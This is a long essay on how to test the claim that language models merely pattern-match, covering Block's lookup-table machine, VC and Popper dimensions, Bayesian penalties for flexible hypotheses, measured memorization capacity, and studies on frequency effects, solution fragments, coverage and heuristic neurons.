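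McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes Block's conclusion that such a machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". The program that searches the list could be a few lines long, but the list would be enormous. If the judge spoke ten times and chose from only a thousand possible remarks each time, the conversation could go 10³⁰ ways. McDermott discusses tables with 10¹⁰⁰ entries or more.

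McDermott thinks people who find the machine obviously stupid are looking at the search program when they should be looking at the table. Someone could take a program that models a human mind, work out in advance every reply it would give, and store them all in a table. In his view, if we would credit the original program with mental states, we should be willing to credit the table with them too. Even someone who rejects this has to include the table when describing the machine, because the search program can't reply without it.

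In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis about language models, the assumption that researchers start from and try to refute. They liken this to the use of Morgan's canon in animal psychology. The hypothesis isn't far-fetched, since neural networks have learned the labels of millions of items even when researchers assigned those labels at random, leaving no rule to find. But Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than Block's machine because the models can also flexibly blend patterns from their training data into new outputs.

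But no conversation within the time limit could refute this null hypothesis, because the table could have contained anything the model says. Evidence against it has to come from elsewhere, such as how much the system can store. McDermott reports a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that would exclude the table on these grounds. They would require a candidate for the Turing test to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world.

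### A rule with one adjustable number

A theory can also hide its complexity in a single number. Here is a rule that labels every point on a line as plus or minus:

label of x = sign of sin(ωx)

The sine function is a wave that is positive between 0 and π, negative between π and 2π, and then repeats. The number ω determines how tightly the waves are packed, and it is the only thing anyone can adjust. Suppose an experiment gives minus at 0.1, plus at 0.01 and minus at 0.001. Setting ω to 1011π fits all three results:

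| x | ωx | ωx without whole turns of 2π | Sign of the sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101.1π | 1.1π | minus |
| 0.01 | 10.11π | 0.11π | plus |
| 0.001 | 1.011π | 1.011π | minus |

The digits of 1011 record the results. The last digit is always 1. Reading left from there, the next three digits give the results at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with 1 for minus and 0 for plus. If the results had been minus, minus and plus, the setting would have been 0111π, or 111π. Each of the eight possible patterns has its own setting. A fourth point at 0.0001 needs another digit on the left, so a minus there would change ω to 11011π. The rule still has only one parameter, but that parameter needs another digit for each new result, just as the defender's list needs another entry.

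Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, explain how to measure this kind of flexibility, which statisticians call capacity. A family of rules shatters a group of points if, however we label the points plus or minus, some rule in the family gives exactly those labels. The family's VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest group it can shatter. For example, straight lines that divide a sheet of paper into a plus side and a minus side can shatter three points that are not in a row. They can't shatter any group of four. If the points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. The lines therefore have a VC dimension of three. The sine rules have an infinite VC dimension, because the trick with the digits works for any number of points.

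If the VC dimension is finite, a researcher who finds a rule that fits the data can calculate a minimum accuracy that the rule will, with a certain probability, reach on future cases. This minimum depends on how many cases the researcher has seen and how well the rule fits them, and it holds only if future cases come independently from the same source as the old ones. If the VC dimension is infinite, even a perfect fit to past results gives no such guarantee.

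Counting parameters would have given the wrong answer here. The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk refutation, equated a theory's simplicity with how easily it could be falsified, and sometimes measured this by the number of adjustable parameters. He considered sine curves simple, but Corfield and colleagues point out that sine rules are a textbook case of high capacity with few parameters, and that some machine learning methods have low capacity despite a very large number of parameters.

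Popper also defined a dimension, which is one less than the size of the smallest group of points that the family fails to shatter. For straight lines on paper it is two, because no line can separate the middle one of three points in a row from the outer two. Popper's dimension suits a scientist who looks for cases that would refute the theory, whereas VC dimension suits someone who receives data passively and wants to know how far to trust a rule that fits.

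The difference is large for the sine rule, which has an infinite VC dimension but a Popper dimension of at most three. The Popper dimension is this low because no setting of ω gives plus, plus, minus and plus at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. If 1 and 2 are both plus, then ω, ignoring multiples of 2π, must lie between 0 and π/2. If 3 is also minus, ω must lie between π/3 and π/2. But then 4ω lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so 4 cannot be plus. Corfield and colleagues' claim that the rule shatters any finite set of distinct points on the line is therefore too strong.

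An experimenter can test a flexible account of a language model in the same way, by using related stories. Even in a long series of unrelated stories, the defender can choose a separate assumption for each one. But an assumption that explains two related stories may commit the defender to a prediction about the next.

### What flexibility costs in probability

A flexible hypothesis can end up less well supported than a more specific one even if no result refutes it. Suppose an experimenter writes twenty new false-belief stories and three people predict how a model will score on them. The first thinks the model tracks beliefs and has a 90% chance of getting each story right. The second thinks it matches surface patterns and has a 30% chance on each. The third also believes in pattern matching but won't commit to a view about what is in the corpus, and so treats all 21 possible scores, from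 0 to 20, as equally likely.

For the first two, the probability of k correct answers is

P(k) = C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is the expected success rate and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k stories the model gets right. The third person gives every score a probability of 1/21.

| Score | Expects 90% | Expects 30% | All scores equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0.190 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.048 |
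| 6 of 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.048 |

If the model gets 17 right, the hypothesis that predicted 90% accuracy gave that result about four times the probability that the flexible hypothesis did. If it gets 6 right, the same is true of the hypothesis that predicted 30%. Neither result rules out the flexible hypothesis, but each favors one of the specific hypotheses over it by about four to one, because the flexible hypothesis spread its probability over scores that did not occur.

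The flexible hypothesis does better when both of its rivals are wrong. A score of 12 is about twelve times more probable on the flexible hypothesis than on the 30% one, and more than a hundred times more probable than on the 90% one. So a flexible hypothesis is sensible for someone who doesn't know what to expect. The calculation counts against someone who claims to have an explanation but can't predict the score any more precisely than someone without one.

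How far the defender falls behind on later tests depends on whether they learn from earlier ones. Suppose the model scores 17 on five different sets of twenty stories. A defender who treats all scores as equally likely each time falls behind by a factor of four on every set, and by a factor of about a thousand after five. Another defender might use the first score to estimate the model's success rate. If they start with an even spread over all possible success rates and update by Bayes' rule, they give a second score of 17 a probability of 0.173, which is almost as good as 0.190. This defender falls behind by a factor of four on the first set, because they didn't know what to expect, and by very little after that.

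### Prediction as a guard against overfitting

Both defenders accommodated the first score, so accommodation alone can't be the problem. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Sober similarly suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting, which means fitting an explanation so closely to the data that it also captures accidental features.

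Such accidents happen easily with language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Say a model gets 17 stories right and misses three. A defender of pattern matching explains the three misses by assuming that the corpus has no stories about lighthouses, few about twins, and none in which a dog eats a note. The experimenter then runs the same 20 stories again and the model misses three different ones, so the defender's assumptions had explained errors that were due to chance.

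A defender who predicts the score on a test that nobody has run can't make this mistake, because there are no chance results yet to fit. The defender could also guard against it by forming an explanation from ten of the stories and trying it on the other ten, or by adding an assumption only if it improves the fit by more than chance would. An explanation reached in either of these ways deserves some credit even though it began as an accommodation.

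Some philosophers have held that only predicted results can support a theory, and others that it makes no difference whether the theory or the result came first. *State of the field* (2013) discusses a scientist who pretends to predict data that she has already gathered. Most of us would think this dishonest, and a natural reason is that she is claiming more support for her theory than she has. On Hitchcock and Sober's proposal, she has hidden that she had a chance to overfit.

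### The corpus as a fixed fact

So far the contents of the corpus have been treated, like ω, as something a theorist can set at will. A defender can object that developers fixed the corpus before the test, and that it either contains a story about an eaten note or doesn't. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse needs to know where the Earth, the Moon and the Sun are, but those positions aren't part of the theory of gravity. In the same way, "the model gives the answer from the most similar story in its corpus" could be a short theory that applies to a very large body of facts.

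This is a good objection, and it succeeds whenever the defender can look up the facts. The sine rule would also be a very specific theory if somebody had measured ω independently. If ω is known to be 1011π, the rule predicts plus at 0.0001, minus at 0.5 and a definite answer nearly everywhere else. The infinite VC dimension is a property of the whole family of rules, in which ω is left open.

If the corpus is secret, however, the defender does not know its contents, even though they are fixed. A defender who sees each score and then decides what the corpus must have contained has much the same freedom as someone who chooses ω. Until someone finds out what the corpus contains, every assumption about it still adds to the length of the theory.

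Even a secret corpus restricts the defender a little, because it stays the same from one test to the next. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, used this kind of constraint to defend explaining animal behaviour by beliefs and desires. He described a "libertine procedure", in which an observer invents a new belief and a new desire for everything an animal does. The observer might say that an animal climbed a tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire at the top, or because it wanted food and thought the top was edible. Such explanations are always available, but they predict nothing, because they don't connect what the animal wants now with what it wanted a minute ago.

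Bennett's remedy was to assume that an animal's basic desires stay the same or change slowly, unless something observable, such as a large meal, explains a quick change. He also required its beliefs to depend systematically on what its senses take in. Under these assumptions, an explanation of what the animal did in the morning limits how we can explain what it does in the afternoon.

A similar rule works for language models. A defender of pattern matching who explains a failure by saying that the corpus contains no stories about eaten notes can't explain a later success by saying that it contains plenty. The rule also applies to belief-tracking. A supporter follows the libertine procedure by explaining one wrong answer with the supposition that the model took Marta to have heard her brother moving the violin, and the next with the supposition that it took her to be deaf.

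### How much a model can store

A model can only have stored the relevant examples if it had room for them, and researchers have measured how much room models have. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no pattern that carries over from one to the next, so a model can only predict them by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers then calculated how many fewer bits it would take to encode the sequences with the help of the trained model, and counted the difference as what the model had stored. As they trained a model on more sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

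They mention a model with 8 billion parameters that developers trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store:

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

That is 3.6 gigabytes, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training data. Ordinary text takes fewer bits per token than random text because much of it is predictable. But even at three bits per token, which is only a guess for illustration, the model could hold fewer than 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of its training data, and would have no room for anything else.

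The models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400. The figure also varies with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier studies. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found a lower bound of 2 bits in one experiment with adapters, which are small sets of parameters that developers add to a finished model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found about 0.785 bits in small networks that learned random labels. But the main conclusion holds whichever figure is right. The 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk, or 32 bits per parameter. If all those bits held training text, the model would still have only one bit for every 59 tokens.

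The parameters of real models also gain little storage from extra digits, unlike ω, which can hold any number of results because it can have any number of digits. When Morris and colleagues doubled parameter precision from 16 bits to 32, average storage rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

A real model therefore can't be Block's machine, because a table with 10³⁰ entries would need at least 10³⁰ bits and the model can store only about 3 × 10¹⁰. It also can't have stored most of its corpus word for word. But the limit does little to counter a defender's suspicion that the model has memorised a famous test. A thousand false-belief stories of a hundred tokens each, at three bits per token, take up 300,000 bits, or about a hundred-thousandth of the model's storage.

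Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. When the text exceeded what a model could store, the model memorised less about individual passages and got better at predicting unseen text. They mention a theory that this happens because a model that runs out of room has to share information between examples. With the largest datasets, the models completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so completing a passage correctly was no longer a sign that a model had stored it. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, whereas a famous passage may appear thousands of times in an ordinary corpus.

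A model with room to memorise its training data won't necessarily do so. Song and Ye trained small networks on division modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They used half of all possible problems for training and the rest for testing. By their formula, storing the training answers for the prime 113 takes about 43,000 bits, roughly the capacity of a network with 55,000 parameters. Some networks large enough to store all these answers still solved the unseen problems as soon as they had learned the training ones. Larger networks memorised first and generalised later. Song and Ye think the order depends on whether memorising or generalising is faster for a network of a given size.

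For several primes, including 113, some networks solved nearly all the problems, seen and unseen, although by this estimate they were slightly too small to store the training answers. Song and Ye take this as a sign that training had found something more compact than the table. For these networks, "it looks up the answer" may be both wrong and more complicated than the alternative, since it needs a table of thousands of entries, while the rule for division fits on one line.

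### Matching to the nearest example

Some pattern-matching methods are very flexible and still make definite predictions. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, stores labelled examples and gives each new item the label of the closest one. With a free choice of examples, it can fit any set of labels on any number of distinct points, so its VC dimension is infinite. But once the examples and the distance measure are fixed, it gives one label for every new item, apart from ties.

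A corpus might contain just two false-belief stories, the one in which Marta goes for a walk and the one in which she watches through the window. The answer is "the cupboard" in the first and "the attic" in the second. In the new story, she stands at the same window with the curtains drawn. If distance is the number of words that differ, the new story is closest to the one with the window, so the rule predicts "the attic". The correct answer is "the cupboard", because Marta couldn't see anything. A model that tracks beliefs should give that answer, so this one test can separate the two explanations.

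A defender might measure distance differently, so that two stories are close if the same people know the same things. Then the new story is closest to the one with the walk, and the rule gives the right answer. But something in the model now has to work out who knows what before it can compare the stories, so the mechanism is no longer simple, even if the defender still calls it "pattern matching".

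So the complexity argument does not apply to a nearest-neighbour explanation with a known corpus and a fixed distance measure, or to a well-specified model of association. Voudouris describes two computer models of how birds such as jays store food, one based on replaying memories of past events and the other on association. Brea and colleagues showed that both could account for the results of 28 experiments. The associative model is a single theory of all these results, as long as nobody chooses new settings for each experiment.

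The argument does apply when the defender specifies the corpus or the distance only after seeing the score, using an assumption that covers only that score. If the assumption covers a whole class of stories and the defender states it before the next test, it still makes the theory longer, but it may explain enough results to justify the added length.

The vaguest version of pattern matching is that the model answers by using regularities it learned from its training data. The argument doesn't apply to this version for a different reason: the claim stays one sentence long however many tests the model takes, because nobody has to add anything to it. But it doesn't imply any of the results, so its shortness is no reason to prefer it to a theory that does.

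## How to state pattern matching so that it can fail

Four of the claims researchers have made about pattern matching are narrower than a general appeal to regularities in the training data and precise enough to test. The first is that a model's accuracy depends on how common the material is in ordinary text. The second is that a model solves a long problem only if it has seen parts of the solution before. The third is that a model succeeds only on questions it can reach by swapping pieces that behaved alike in training. The fourth is that the network contains a collection of narrow rules.

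### Accuracy follows frequency

If a model answers by resemblance to earlier examples, it should do better on things that come up often in its training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, turned this into a number. They used three models from the research group EleutherAI, whose training corpus is public, and counted how often whole numbers occur in it. Then they asked the models for products such as 23 × 18 and calculated

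performance gap = accuracy on the most common 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least common 10%

With two worked examples, the largest model, GPT-J, got 35.9% of the products right, and the gap between its accuracy on common and rare numbers was 77.6 percentage points. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher when the first number was 24 than when it was 23. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers in this experiment occur millions of times in the training corpus.

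This version of pattern matching would be wrong if a model were equally accurate on common and rare items of equal difficulty. Such items are hard to find. For example, the number 10 is more common than 87, but also easier to multiply by. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that they may have missed other factors.

The test also needs a model that makes mistakes, because a perfect score gives a gap of zero however the model gets its answers. This happened when GPT-J converted decades into years, which only requires putting a zero on the end of the number. After 16 examples it got everything right, so there was no gap.

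In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used tasks in which the probability of the text should make no difference. Decoding a shift cipher, for example, means moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet, whether the message is sensible or nonsense. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless predicted that, because developers train models to predict the next word, accuracy would be higher when the task is common, when the right answer is likely text and, to a lesser degree, when the question is likely text.

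The predictions held. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. How common the task was also mattered. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places is over a hundred times more common on the internet than one that shifts them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but from the 12-place cipher it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

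This mistake is a fluent English sentence of about the right length, which suggests that the model was filling in what people usually write. But it could do that and also apply the cipher. By Bayes' rule:

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right is how well a message fits the code, and the second is how likely anyone is to write it. Suppose a model decodes letters unreliably and ends up with two messages that fit equally well, one fifty times more likely as English. It should choose the more likely one, and it will be right 50 times out of 51. People do the same when they read smudged handwriting. So a frequency effect is evidence that the model relies on what is common, but not that it has no rule.

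In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tests. The probability of the answer still mattered, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. But o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, a result that the frequency version of the pattern-matching account rules out.

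McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference. This is an auxiliary assumption, and they tested it by making two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the messages were less likely, it was better at the 13-place cipher than the 12-place one. They also counted the tokens o1 used. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but the second task took far more tokens. In three of the five tasks, though, the common and rare versions took almost the same number.

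These percentages are two years old and can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026. Anyone who repeats the test will probably need harder items, and should decide beforehand how hard the items may get and how large a gap to expect. Otherwise, a defender of the pattern-matching account can respond to every gap of zero by asking for harder items.

### Matching parts of a solution

A model that has never seen a problem may still have seen pieces of its solution. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models solve multi-step problems by matching such pieces, without learning the general procedure. To define these pieces precisely, they drew each problem as a computation graph, in which every number is a point with arrows from the numbers used to calculate it.

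Here is 7 × 49 by long multiplication:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 9 | 63 |
| 2 | last digit of 63 | 3 |
| 3 | carry from 63 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 × 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 28 + 6 | 34 |
| 6 | write 34 in front of 3 | 343 |

The full computation of a number consists of that number and everything used to compute it. For the 34 in step 5, that means steps 1, 3, 4 and 5. A full computation counts as seen if the same one occurs in a training problem.

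Suppose we test a model on 7 × 49, and its training data contain 7 × 39 and 7 × 42. Working out 7 × 39 also starts with 7 × 9 = 63, so it includes writing the 3 and carrying the 6. Working out 7 × 42 includes 7 × 4 = 28. But neither includes 28 + 6 = 34, because 7 × 39 adds the 6 to 21 and 7 × 42 adds a 1 to the 28. A model that can only match fragments should get as far as 3, 6 and 28 and then have to guess. If we add 7 × 149 to the training data, the model has seen 28 + 6 = 34, and only the last step is new. Adding 7 × 151 instead shouldn't help, although it is a problem of the same size, because it contains neither 7 × 9 nor 7 × 4.

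If this version is right, a model can't solve problems whose fragments it has never seen. Dziri and colleagues tested this by training GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then solved nearly all new problems of the kind it had trained on, but failed on ones that needed longer or wider calculations. Training it on worked solutions didn't fix this, and neither did continuing training for 420,000 steps.

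Dziri and colleagues also looked for the fragments themselves. The full computations in problems that the model solved had occurred significantly more often in its extra training than those in problems it got wrong. The model had not practised multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, and 82.3% of its correct answers to these problems came with at least one mistake in the written steps. They suggest that such answers may come from products that were frequent in the original training data, but they couldn't check this because OpenAI has not published GPT-3's corpus.

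They had more success with a surface cue that they predicted from the arithmetic. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so anyone who knows that 7 × 9 ends in 3 knows that 7 × 49 does too. They measured such shortcuts by relative information gain:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, a part of the answer, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing X, a part of the question. If Y is the last digit of a product and X is the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied, no uncertainty remains and the gain is 1. Dziri and colleagues predicted that models would learn the shortcuts with a high gain, and the models did. A partly correct product is therefore weak evidence that a model has carried out the whole multiplication.

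The failure on larger problems is harder to interpret, because a model that knows the procedure but sometimes slips would also fail on them. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its slips are independent, it will finish ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues prove more general results of this kind and note that they apply to any highly accurate but imperfect way of estimating the steps, which would include a person working by hand. To separate matching from slips, an experimenter should compare results on problems of the same size, such as 7 × 49 after training on 7 × 149 and after training on 7 × 151. The fragment count is closer to such a test, but common fragments may also be easier.

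A defender also has to specify how large the fragments are. If a single fact such as 7 × 9 = 63 counts as a fragment, a child who uses the times tables to do long multiplication is matching fragments too. The claim is interesting only if the model needs fragments that span several steps.

GPT-4 scored 59% in this study when multiplying two three-digit numbers, but that result is for a model from 2023. A current system might use a calculator, so a tester would have to switch such tools off. Even then, a high score on multiplying large numbers wouldn't refute the fragment version unless the tester knew which fragments were in the training data.

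### Success only within coverage

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give the most exact definition of the four. They call two fragments functionally equivalent if swapping one for the other has never changed the result in the training data. A small example with postal deliveries shows what a learner can do with that:

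| Address | Day | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Mill Lane | Monday | 9:00 |
| 4 Church Road | Monday | 9:00 |
| 12 Mill Lane | Tuesday | 11:00 |

Suppose a learner is asked when the post will arrive at 4 Church Road on Tuesday. The two addresses had the same delivery time on Monday, so the learner can treat them as interchangeable and answer 11:00. It doesn't need to know that, in this town, the address determines the postal round, and the round and the day determine the time.

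The general definition has a number k for the strength of the evidence. Take two fragments that occupy the same positions in an input, such as two addresses. They are functionally k-equivalent if:

1. the training data contain at least k pairs of inputs that are identical except that one has the first fragment and the other has the second, and
2. both inputs in every such pair have the same output.

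Two possible inputs are linked if they differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. The k-coverage of the training data consists of the training inputs and every input that a chain of links connects to one of them. On this definition, pattern matching is generalisation by such swaps, so it can't reach inputs outside the k-coverage.

In the example, Tuesday at 4 Church Road is in the 1-coverage. It isn't in the 2-coverage, because the addresses have only Monday in common and one match could be a coincidence. Wednesday at 4 Church Road is outside even the 1-coverage, because nobody recorded a Wednesday delivery at either address. If Wednesday records gave different times for the two addresses, the addresses would not be equivalent and Tuesday would be outside the 1-coverage too.

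Anyone who has the training data can work out the coverage before testing the model. If the model then reliably gets items outside that coverage right, it must be using something other than pattern matching in this sense, perhaps a general property of the task. For example, a learner who has noticed that order never matters in addition can work out 58 + 37 from 37 + 58, even if 58 has never come first in any example.

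Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on puzzles built like the delivery table. Each puzzle had three symbols. The first two determined a hidden intermediate result, which together with the third determined the answer. They filled in the underlying tables at random so that there were no other regularities to exploit. The main experiment used 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples.

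Accuracy on items outside the coverage stayed at about 2%, the rate for guessing among 50 symbols. This result is weak support for pattern matching, because any reasoner would also have had to guess. Each item required an entry from a random table that could not be inferred from the training data.

The results inside the coverage are more informative. Five thousand examples were enough to put every test item of the familiar kind in the 1-coverage. Yet even with 10,000, the models learned well-supported items much faster than weakly supported ones. So k predicted which individual items a model would get right, which a general appeal to similarity can't do.

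Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a learner needs if it works by swaps alone. For n symbols, the number of training examples that it needs to solve every puzzle of the familiar kind grows, apart from small corrections, as

N ∝ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

For k = 2 the exponent is 2.25. In the experiments it was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols made the models need almost five times as many examples. The exponent was about the same for models ranging from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. If the models had found a more efficient method than swapping, they should have needed less data.

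The theory also predicts failure when one symbol affects the result both directly and through an intermediate step. Suppose the street and house number together determine the postal round, but the number also affects the delivery time directly, because the postman serves low numbers first. Two addresses on the same round are then interchangeable only if they have the same number. Chang and colleagues built a puzzle with this structure, and the models failed to master it even when trained on 50,000 of the about 61,000 possible examples. After 36,000 passes through the data, one model reached 96% accuracy. The researchers found that it represented the same intermediate result separately for different values of the symbol that acts twice, as the theory predicts.

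When the models learned to write down the intermediate result before the answer, they needed much less data. In puzzles with one more step, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. But they still didn't fully master the puzzle in which one symbol acts twice.

All this applies to small models in tasks designed to leave them little except swaps, so it can't show whether a commercial model of 2026 uses only swaps when a task allows other methods. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) applies a related idea to somewhat larger models, Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B, both already pretrained on ordinary text. It also points out that earlier work on coverage deals with new combinations of data within one task, while a model may also have to combine tasks in new ways. Applying the exact definition to a commercial model would require its whole training corpus and a way to decide which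 pieces of ordinary language count as fragments.

### A bundle of narrow rules

Frequency, fragments and coverage all concern how a model's answers relate to its training data. Researchers can also look inside the network for the patterns it uses. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) did this for simple arithmetic problems in four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. It concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each apply to some problems and push the model towards certain answers, rather than stored answers or a general procedure.

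One of their examples is 226 − 68 = 158. A neuron, one of the network's small computing units, is strongly active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. A few invented rules show how such hints could combine. If both numbers are even, the answer is even, which leaves 16 candidates between 150 and 180. If the numbers end in 6 and 8, the answer ends in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A rule that favours answers between 140 and 160 then picks out 158. In the real model, the rules add to the scores of possible answers instead of eliminating candidates one after another, and the answer with the highest score is chosen.

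Nikankin and colleagues found the neurons that matter by running the model on one sum, replacing a neuron's activity with its activity on a different sum, and measuring how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for most of the model's performance on each type of sum. The researchers then defined kinds of rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is in a certain range", and compared each neuron's activity with the sums the rule should apply to. They matched 91% of the neurons to at least one kind of rule.

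That percentage alone wouldn't be convincing, because someone who defines enough kinds of rules will find a match for almost any neuron. But the explanation also predicts that switching off the neurons for one kind of rule should do more damage to sums where the rule applies than to others. Equal damage to both would count against the explanation. On average the damage was greater where the rule applied, and accuracy on those sums fell by 29 percentage points from about 95%. When the researchers instead chose a sum and switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to it, accuracy fell much further.

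The explanation did less well at predicting the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues thought the model might go wrong when too few rules applied, but in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more rule neurons applied to the sums it got wrong. They also considered that the rules might give too little support to the correct answer. That support was weaker for the sums the model got wrong, but only slightly.

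The models in this study treat a number such as 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that receives numbers digit by digit might work differently, because the procedures people learn at school depend on separating the digits. The researchers also chose the kinds of rules, so they may have imposed human categories on the network.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, inferred narrow rules from a model's behaviour without looking inside. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They wanted to know whether it had found Newton's law of gravitation, on which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

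m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

A model that had organised its knowledge of orbits around this law should easily learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave the model some true forces to learn from, and it predicted the rest badly. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When the predictions came from a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, the program found the correct law each time.

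Missing information may partly explain the orbit model's failure. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's path hardly does, so the positions contain little information about that mass. This can't fully explain the failure, because three of the five formulas left out the distance between planet and sun, which the model could work out from the positions.

The results are strong evidence against the idea that the model relied on one law of gravitation in the new task, but weaker evidence that it had a set of narrower laws. A program that searches for formulas will return one even if the numbers follow no simple formula, and it may return a different one each time. Vafa and colleagues accordingly write that the model extrapolates "as if" it constructed a different law for each sample.

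Vafa and colleagues suggested a more specific rule for models trained on the board game Othello, in which two different positions can allow exactly the same next moves. A model trained to predict moves would tend to treat such positions as the same, even in a new task where the difference matters. Their results fit this rule for every type of model they tested. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

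The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that the orbit model is about ten thousand times smaller than the largest language models, which may have abilities it lacks. But it also reports that Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025, by putting the orbital data in the prompt. These models also predicted orbits well but produced strange force laws, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data. A model that can recite the law may therefore still not use it when given only numbers. Someone would have to repeat the test on the models that have since succeeded these.

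### How many rules are too many?

As with assumptions about a secret corpus, a defender who adds a rule for every unexpected answer ends up with a list of results. Whether this has happened depends on how fast the bundle of rules grows as researchers test more problems, not on any fixed number of rules. Suppose 60 rules account for a model's answers to 1,000 subtractions. If 65 rules account for its answers to 10,000, the bundle is a good theory, because five more rules covered 9,000 new results. If it takes 600 rules, the bundle is growing as fast as the data and only records the results.

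By this standard, the Othello rule does very well, since it is one sentence long and applies to any two positions with the same legal moves. The five orbit formulas do badly, because there is one for each sample and nobody could use them to predict the sixth.

The arithmetic rules are somewhere in between. Llama3-8B represents whole numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens, which allows about 500,000 subtractions without negative answers. Some 3,200 neurons account for most of the model's performance on them, or one neuron for every 157 subtractions, which is far from one rule per result. However, each neuron has thousands of adjustable weights, and together these could store every answer. The stronger evidence against one rule per result is that a few kinds of rules describe most of the neurons, and that switching off the neurons of one kind impairs the model on roughly the problems it should.

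A defender could go further by working out the rules from half of the sums and then predicting the model's answers to the other half, including the wrong ones.

### Whether a confirmed version is still "only" pattern matching

The four versions rule out different results, and a tester needs different information to check them:

| Version | What would count against it | What the tester needs | Evidence so far |
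|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Equal accuracy on common and rare items of equal difficulty, if the model makes enough mistakes to reveal a gap | An estimate of how common the items are | Large gaps in GPT-J and GPT-4; in o1-preview, a clear effect of likely answers but a patchy one of common tasks |
| Fragments | Success on problems whose fragments, of a stated depth, were not in the training data | The steps of the training problems | GPT-3 failed on larger problems, but slips could also explain this |
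| Coverage | Reliable success outside the coverage | All the training inputs | Predicts the successes of small models on random puzzles, and one kind of failure |
| Bundle of rules | Equal damage to all problems when one rule's neurons are off, or one law that fits every sample | Access to the network, or many of its errors | Good for arithmetic in four models; weak as an account of the orbits |

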